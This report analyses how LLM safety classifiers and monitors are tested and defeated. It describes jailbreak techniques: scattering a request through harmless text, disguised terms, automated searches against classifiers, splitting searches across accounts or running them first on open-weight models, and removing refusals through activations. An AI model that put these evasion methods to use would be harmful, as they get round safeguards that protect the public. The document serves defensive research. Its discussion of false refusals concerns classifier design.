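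Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material, one that reads requests and one that reads answers. The training data also included a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor, to reduce false refusals. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can amend the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

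An improved version had much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts of its own, and the classifiers cut the share that got harmful answers from Claude from 86% to 4.4%. The test was static, and many of the prompts used known attacks, whose style the classifiers' training data also imitated. The result is therefore better evidence about variations on known jailbreaks than about new ones.

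The classifiers increased the compute required by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. Later accounts, including Anthropic's own, give 0.38% as the share of production traffic that the system refused, rather than as the increase in refusals.

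In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of Claude guarded by classifiers to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company running a real service could investigate accounts that set off many alarms and retrain the classifiers against the attacks those users had found.

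### Reading the answer together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic then found two weaknesses in the design with two separate classifiers. An attacker could get a harmful request past the request classifier by splitting it into pieces and scattering them through a long, harmless-looking text. The attacker could also have Claude answer in disguised terms, such as harmless names for dangerous chemicals. Such an answer may look innocent to a classifier that checks it without the request, because only the request shows what the terms stand for.

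Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the request first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes, each time together with the request and everything written so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier keeps its earlier calculations in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The researchers found that it needed no special training, because the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The new arrangement took about 50% more computing than the old pair, because the answer classifier had been a smaller model.

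Paid outsiders tried to jailbreak both systems into answering eight questions about weapons. An AI grader used a list of important details to compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a jailbreak that got answers to at least six of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as well as the unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system, or 0.0187 per thousand, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 0.0088 per thousand.

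The rate therefore fell by about half, but the numbers are very small. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, and every query equally likely to reveal a weakness, the newer one would still have done at least this well by luck about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed also suggests that the newer system is harder to break. Four jailbreaks of the older system worked on all eight questions, and by the testers' own estimates they took 27 hours on average to find. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. The systems also guarded different models (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4), though Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

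### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most traffic is so plainly harmless that a much weaker classifier can clear it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier reads every exchange, and the larger one reads only what the small one flags. If the two cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the first passes on a share $q$ of the traffic, the average cost is

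$$C=c_1+q\,c_2.$$

In their system, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2=1$, the average compute per input is $0.333+0.1=0.433$, less than half of what running the larger classifier on everything would take. The first stage accounts for $0.333/0.433\approx 77\%$ of that, so to save much more, a developer has to reduce the compute the first stage uses. Passing on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would only lower the average to 0.383.

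The first stage can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, because an alarm only triggers a second check. Misses matter more, since the second stage checks only what the first flags. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 98% of those, the system blocks about 96%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks from their earlier tests.

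The two-stage system reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient model in the second stage alone gave a threefold reduction, so the cascade contributed less. Testers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five produced answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

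However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in a bounty programme can therefore make more than half a million queries and still miss what specialists with better tools can find. If they find no universal jailbreak, that is only weak evidence that a capable attacker couldn't find one.

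### A probe inside the model

The cheapest way to cut the cost of the first stage is to reuse work that the main model has already done. Its activations already help to distinguish harmful from harmless text. A linear probe is a small detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probability of harm is

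$$p_t=\sigma(z_t),\qquad z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,$$

where $W$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from all of the model's layers, which worked better than using only some of them.

For example, they calculated that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer would need $2\times 46\times 4096\approx 377{,}000$ arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

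A probe that reacts to single tokens would stop many harmless answers because of one odd word. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the last $M=16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose one token scores 10, which alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.99%, and the 15 tokens before it each score −2. The average is $(10-30)/16=-1.25$, a probability of 22%. Sixteen tokens that each score a moderate 2 give 88%, because no low scores pull the average down. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

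The training labels caused another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, after which one turns to making a weapon. An ordinary training objective would treat the lesson as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the score for it towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token by how harmful the probe already considered the text:

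$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, $-\log\sigma(\bar z_t)$ when $y=1$ and $-\log(1-\sigma(\bar z_t))$ when $y=0$. With $\tau=1$, the value they used, a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score the chemistry lesson low with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score when the weapon comes up. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which suits a system where one alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

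Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by testers whose work they had never used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, though it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. As they acknowledge, these results may be slightly too favourable, because they counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

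Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, probably because the probe uses the main model's own processing of the text. To get past the combination, an attacker has to find a text that misleads both.

### The production version

The final system uses the probe as the first stage and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

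$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

An exchange with a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 gets a final score of −0.7, so the second stage can cancel a false alarm from the first. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Since the probe uses almost no compute, average compute is about 0.055 on the scale used earlier, compared with 0.433 for the system with two external classifiers. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

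| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

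The saving in computing is the best supported of these results. If the oldest system in the table increased the computing needed to run Claude by roughly the 23.7% reported in 2025, the newest increases it by less than 1%. An increase that small gives a developer little financial reason to run a model without a classifier.

The evidence for greater robustness is much weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. That is the lowest rate in the table, but a system as vulnerable as the oldest one would do at least this well by luck about one time in seven. The 2025 public demonstration yielded one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

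The rate per query is also hard to interpret because it depends on how the testers work. For the last two systems, Anthropic stopped counting queries against a fixed allowance, replaced four of the eight questions, gave the testers sample questions with their marking lists, and changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks. Testers without a query limit may try each idea more times, which lowers the rate without making the system safer. The sample questions, however, probably made the testers more effective.

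Anthropic designed the systems, ran the tests and set the marking rules. But it paid outsiders up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, which is a considerably better test than a company trying its own attacks, and it published the failures along with the successes. All the tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, a domain in which developers can accept some false refusals and describe fairly precisely what to block. The results provide little evidence about fraud, harassment or cyberattacks, where the same request may come from a criminal or from somebody doing an ordinary job. The tests also did not establish how the classifiers would fare against a fully automated attack, and the UK AI Security Institute later succeeded with one.

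Even a good classifier depends on the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in their infrastructure sometimes worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end, since a harmful exchange that never reaches the classifier is as dangerous as one it misses.

### Who gets blocked

The 0.05% rate comes from a "shadow" deployment on real traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored exchanges without acting on the result. At that rate, it would block 500 exchanges in a million, compared with 3,800 at the 0.38% rate reported for the first generation.

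Most of the 500 are probably mistakes. If a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the system catches a share $s$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of all traffic, then the proportion of blocks that fall on harmful exchanges is

$$\frac{\pi s}{f}.$$

Suppose that 20 exchanges in a million are harmful and the system catches all of them. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it blocks 500 exchanges in a million, of which 480 (96%) are harmless. At 0.38%, it blocks 3,800, of which 3,780 (99.5%) are harmless. These percentages depend on the assumed figure of 20. If 400 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, only 20% of the blocks at the lower rate would be mistaken. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so the false refusal rate is unknown, though it can't be higher than about 0.05% of all traffic.

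The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the progress. Anthropic's own reconstruction of the older design refused 0.073% of exchanges in production traffic. Measured that way, the new system blocks about a third fewer exchanges than the old one. It blocks more than the two intermediate versions, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%, so some of the saving in computing may have led to more refusals for harmless users.

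Mistaken blocks have a negligible effect on most people. If they were spread evenly, a person with 1,000 exchanges a year would be blocked about once every two years. But a classifier trained to detect chemical and biological weapons makes most of its mistakes on chemistry and biology. Suppose 5,000 exchanges in a million come close to these subjects, and all 480 mistaken blocks fall among them. Nearly one in ten of those exchanges would be blocked. A toxicologist could be blocked several times in a working day, even though the system's overall refusal rate is 0.05%. The developer can raise the threshold, which reduces refusals but misses more attacks, or accept more of these refusals for a wider margin of safety, as Anthropic did when it chose broader blocking for Claude Fable 5.

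## Tests in which the attack adapts to the defence

Anthropic paid outsiders to find new ways past its classifiers. Many other developers have instead tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or with a standard search program not adapted to the defence. Both kinds of test tend to overstate the protection. The attacks on a public list worked against older models, and a defence's designers have usually seen them.

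A static test applies a fixed change $\tau$ to each request. In an adaptive test, the attacker can use any change from the set $T_B(L)$, which contains everything a search with budget $B$ can find against the defended system $L$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}(B)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{P\in D}\;\max_{\tau\in T_B(L)}J\big(L(\tau(P)),P\big).$$

Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks, but the other works on every request. The average attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 on each request will always succeed.

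*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Researchers who attacked image classifiers usually allowed only tiny changes to each pixel, and a program could reliably find the most damaging ones. Text attacks have no such limit, and people still find better ones than programs do. Results can also be misleading when a defence and its testers rely on the same AI judge. If the defence blocks every answer the judge labels harmful, it gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

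### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Most original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

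Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds text that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time.

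Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit breakers, which had stopped most of the jailbreaks in Chen and colleagues' static tests, stopped none of the adaptive ones. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

Four of the defences tested are filters that inspect text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time.

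The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the suspicious text and an instruction to repeat a secret key, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key. The attackers bypassed it every time. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless instruction to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent uses the same tools in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

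Nasr and colleagues tested most of the defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, calendars and similar office work while an attacker hides instructions in its data. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
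| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard protected best against the adaptive attack, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. The two prompting defences barely affected ordinary tasks but gave almost no protection.

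The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static test would have made any defence added to the model appear perfect. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence. With the defences, it succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates.

The study is weaker evidence about jailbreaks of commercial chatbots than its headline suggests. The researchers tested only RPO and circuit breakers against requests for harmful content; they tested the other ten defences against prompt injection. Apart from Model Armor, whose design is secret, the filters were small classifiers, and the attacker received their confidence scores. The researchers also allowed themselves a great deal of computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that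 would take. The last column of the table suggests that breaking a defence often took little effort.

In an online competition with over 500 participants, people and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination. The program, which was allowed up to 800 queries per combination, succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people because it sets a single run of the program against hundreds of participants. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Human testers are still worth paying for, since together they broke combinations that the program did not.

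Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones, and that adversarial training works only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop. Adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence, though. When Shah and colleagues trained attackers against models hardened with activation consistency training, the attackers succeeded on between 0% and 33% of requests. But a defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one, so developers have to repeat these tests as attacks improve.

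### Luck and learning over repeated attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can help distinguish whether an attacker that succeeds after repeated tries learned from the earlier replies or was lucky. In each of its 21 scenarios, an AI attacker tries to make a model break the rules of its task, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged score for a scientific paper. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the model's earlier replies. The model starts afresh each round, as a commercial model does when a user opens a new chat.

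In one study, three models competed in 945 contests, and each played both attacker and defender. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising when the contests stopped.

Luck alone could produce a rise of that size. If each of 15 independent rounds has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{15}\approx 14\%$. The team therefore ran a separate experiment on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts but letting only some see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers who could see this history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't succeeded in none.

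The experiments also show why a list of old attacks makes a poor test. Jain, Hartmann and Li saved the messages from 62 successful contests and sent them again. They worked in 67.2% of trials against the model that they had originally defeated, but in only 11.8% of trials against the other two. A developer who tested a new model with attacks collected from another could easily conclude that it was secure. (Transfer wasn't always so poor, as attacks on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.)

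When the target could remember the earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% with the same attacker instructions. It was only 14.8% when the researchers rewrote those instructions for a target with a memory, which suggests that the drop wasn't just a result of unsuitable instructions. Each rate comes from 54 contests on only three scenarios. The benchmark mostly covers prompt injection and leaked secrets, and the models had no real tools, so the rates don't apply directly to requests for dangerous knowledge.

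### An automated attack on commercial classifiers

Commercial services give an attacker much less information than Nasr and colleagues had. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated attack still got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 when it could see only whether the system had blocked each request. The jailbreaks were universal, since they also worked on harmful biology questions that the search hadn't used.

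| System | Average score | Average of best scores in 50 attempts per question | Queries used by the search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | About $330 |
| The same jailbreak, with better prompting for answers | 68% | 80.4% | The same search | Not stated separately |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | About $210 |

The percentages are marks for the content of the answers, not attack success rates. The Institute checked each answer for specific technical details, so a score of 25.5% means the average answer earned about a quarter of the marks. The score against Anthropic's system was zero before the attack.

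Several hundred dollars is little compared with the thousands of hours people had spent attacking the same kind of classifier, but it doesn't include the months the Institute's specialists spent developing the attack. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. But once someone has working software, each further search could be cheap, so the long development time protects a service only while few people have the software.

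The search defeated only the classifier. To get past the main model's own refusals, UK AISI added a basic jailbreak that a person had found, which it says is much easier to develop. The more important caveat is that the attack on OpenAI's system ran on accounts exempt from bans, and UK AISI expects that the repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. OpenAI has described similar arrangements for joint testing of its biosecurity safeguards, in which it switched off some protections and enforcement so that UK AISI could examine individual parts.

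### Counting flags

A classifier that judges each request alone treats the 600,000th attempt like the first, so the attacker can keep trying until the money runs out. The Institute therefore recommends monitoring across requests, which it calls "batch-level" monitoring. It says better classifiers may not be enough, because the same program can search for a way past the new version.

The simplest such system counts how often the classifier flags each account. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's production classifiers refuse 0.05% of traffic. Suppose that they wrongly flag harmless requests at this rate, and that each flag is independent of the others. An account with 2,000 harmless requests can then expect

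$$2{,}000\times0.0005=1$$

flag. The number of flags $N$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. The chance of ten or more is

$$P(N\ge10)=\sum_{k=10}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}\approx1.1\times10^{-7},$$

or about one in nine million. A company with nine million accounts of this kind could act on every account that reached ten flags and expect to hit just one innocent user.

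If the classifier blocked half of an automated search's attempts, the search would reach that limit after about 20 queries. A search of 660,000 queries would produce 330,000 flags, so with a ban at the tenth flag the attacker would need about 33,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would cost a hundred times as much as the Institute's search. So a classifier that someone can beat for $330 may still be useful if the company counts the blocked attempts and acts on them.

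### Users whose flags are not independent

Real flags aren't independent, because the mistaken ones fall mostly on the same people, such as biologists. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a professional whose harmless requests the classifier flags 1% of the time, and the rate for everyone else is very slightly lower, so the overall rate stays at 0.05%. In 2,000 requests, the professional can expect 20 flags and has a 99.5% chance of reaching the limit of ten. Nine million accounts would include 9,000 such professionals, and nearly all of them would reach the limit. If 100 real attackers reached it too, about 99% of the accounts at or over the limit would belong to innocent people.

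Security professionals, who test software by attacking it, have the same problem with classifiers for cyberattacks. A company could raise the limit, but this would also give attackers more attempts. It could instead have a person review an account after its tenth flag, though reviewing 9,000 accounts takes many people.

Vetting helps some of these users. Anthropic said in 2025 that it exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions after manually checking their organisation and its information security. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards for GPT-5.5. Vetting suits a large laboratory better than a student or an independent researcher, who may have no organisation to vouch for them.

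The system may also count the same mistake ten times if a harmless document sets off the classifier and stays in the chat for ten more messages. Counting flagged conversations instead of individual flags would avoid this, but it would let an attacker make unlimited attempts within a single chat.

Similarity between requests is a better sign of a search. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already refused, and describes them as a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts. A toxicologist's 20 flagged requests would probably cover many different questions, while a search program's would repeat the same question with small changes around it. The toxicologist might still rephrase a refused question two or three times, so the monitor would have to tolerate some repetition.

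Another approach compares an account's traffic with ordinary traffic as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Software first turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $u$ and $u'$ are requests from the traffic under examination, $v$ and $v'$ come from a stock of harmless requests, and $k$ measures the similarity of two requests, then

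$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)].$$

The value is near zero when the two sets of requests have the same character, and rises when requests in one set resemble each other more than they resemble requests in the other set. The developer uses only harmless traffic to set the alarm level, so the method needs no examples of attacks. The method worked on fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, including traffic that mixed several users. But the attackers in these tests were trying to copy a model by collecting its answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about searches for jailbreaks.

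### Searches spread over many accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can keep each one below any limit. To catch this, a monitor has to compare requests from different users as they arrive. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this to detect cyberattacks by AI agents, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score $s_t$. The system then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers $e_t$ and compares it with the centres $c_j$ of existing groups of similar requests:

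$$j^\star=\arg\max_j\,\langle e_t,c_j\rangle.$$

If no existing group matches the request well, it starts a new one. Otherwise it joins the closest group, which keeps its most suspicious members in memory after removing duplicates. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, or a single request looks suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the new request together with the suspicious ones and decides whether they belong to one attack. Several mildly suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore lead to a refusal, even if none would have alone.

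Comparing a request with the group centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay, because the language model processes very few groups.

The team hid attacks in simulated traffic from harmless coding and web agents.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
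|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts caught more attacks in both cases, but it caught fewer of them when there was more harmless traffic. A commercial service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. The false refusal rate of 1.47% is also a serious problem. It is about 30 times the 0.05% rate for Anthropic's classifiers, although one figure counts conversations and the other single exchanges. A company could hardly refuse so many harmless users automatically, so a system like this might be more useful for choosing which accounts a person should review.

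Brown and colleagues then gave six people full knowledge of how the monitor worked and had them attack successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. Although designed for divided cyberattacks, the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different identities. It flagged these jailbreaks more often as related activity built up across sessions. Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

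### What the company has to store

A company can count flags by storing one number per account, but to recognise a rewritten request, or match it with one from another account, it has to keep the text or some representation of it. Many business customers pay for "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. This may matter a great deal to a hospital or law firm.

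In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI concedes that some serious risks may become visible only over several interactions, while its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone. OpenAI proposes to address this with Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the data can stay on equipment the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. OpenAI then receives only a narrow safety signal, not the text. How well this works depends on what the signal contains. A bare warning would protect privacy, but OpenAI might not be able to tell from it whether it had found a criminal or a security researcher. It would also be hard to match with warnings from other customers.

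The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic decided to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company argued that it needed the data to catch attacks spread over several requests, and expected the policy to be unpopular and bad for business. It has since softened the rule. Businesses with zero-retention policies will be able to keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data, which will leave Anthropic with little of their traffic to search for patterns.

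### What the two companies have changed

The Institute showed its results to Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. It reports that both have developed measures against this particular attack, but doesn't describe them. Keeping the details secret makes sense while attackers could use them, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the companies have blocked one search program or made searches harder in general.

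Anthropic's data retention policy is at least aimed at the weakness the Institute exposed. OpenAI has announced more changes. It says in *Path to Astra* that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and used intensive automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks and improve its coverage of them. For GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model itself to refuse more reliably and improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

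The share of attacks that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at the lower rate would still have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, so the safeguards around the model have to stop or detect these attempts.

OpenAI also reports that it retests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated searches against it. The new searches are better evidence, because the retests are static and show only that old faults haven't returned. Outside confirmation can be hard to get. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards in response to a jailbreak from the Institute, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

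OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This makes a search harder for an attacker whose account has already been flagged. It could also cause Astra to refuse more harmless requests from security professionals who are often flagged by mistake.

### Models that anyone can download

Monitoring across requests works only if the requests pass through the developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machine, where the developer can't count flags or ban an account. The developer wouldn't see a search of 660,000 queries, or even a much larger one. The user can also leave out any classifier that the developer supplied with the model.

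White-box access also gives the attacker far more information than the yes or no that the Institute's program got from each query. An attacker who trains the model to stop refusing doesn't need to search at all. Rando and colleagues point out that such an attacker doesn't care if the changes damage the model's other abilities, as long as the model still provides the harmful information.

A developer who finds a weakness in a commercial service can change the service for all users within hours or days. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. The only protection included in the weights is what training put there. In Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues largely undid that protection by subtracting a single shift from the model's activations.

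Open models also weaken monitoring of closed ones. An attacker can search on a downloaded model for as long as necessary, then send only the finished jailbreaks to a commercial service. The service receives a handful of attempts instead of hundreds of thousands, perhaps too few to reach any sensible limit. Many jailbreaks don't transfer, as the 11.8% success rate in Jain, Hartmann and Li's replays suggests, but an attacker with a large stock needs only one that does.

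## Deployed models: the Fable 5 suspension and outside audits

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Three days later, after a report that somebody had jailbroken Fable 5, the US government restricted access to both. The tests described so far measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not what happens when someone reports one in a widely used model.

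### Eighteen days under export controls

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The government cited national security authorities and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the duration of the controls as 19 days.

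The directive didn't explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the researchers used an automated search or an adversarial suffix.

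When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. That conclusion is convincing for the vulnerabilities but less so for the demonstration code, because a few days later Anthropic listed exploit development among the cyber uses Fable 5 should block. The account of the evidence also comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model.

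Anthropic complied with the directive but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new model releases. The objection has some merit, because testers have found at least narrow jailbreaks in almost every system they have examined closely. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

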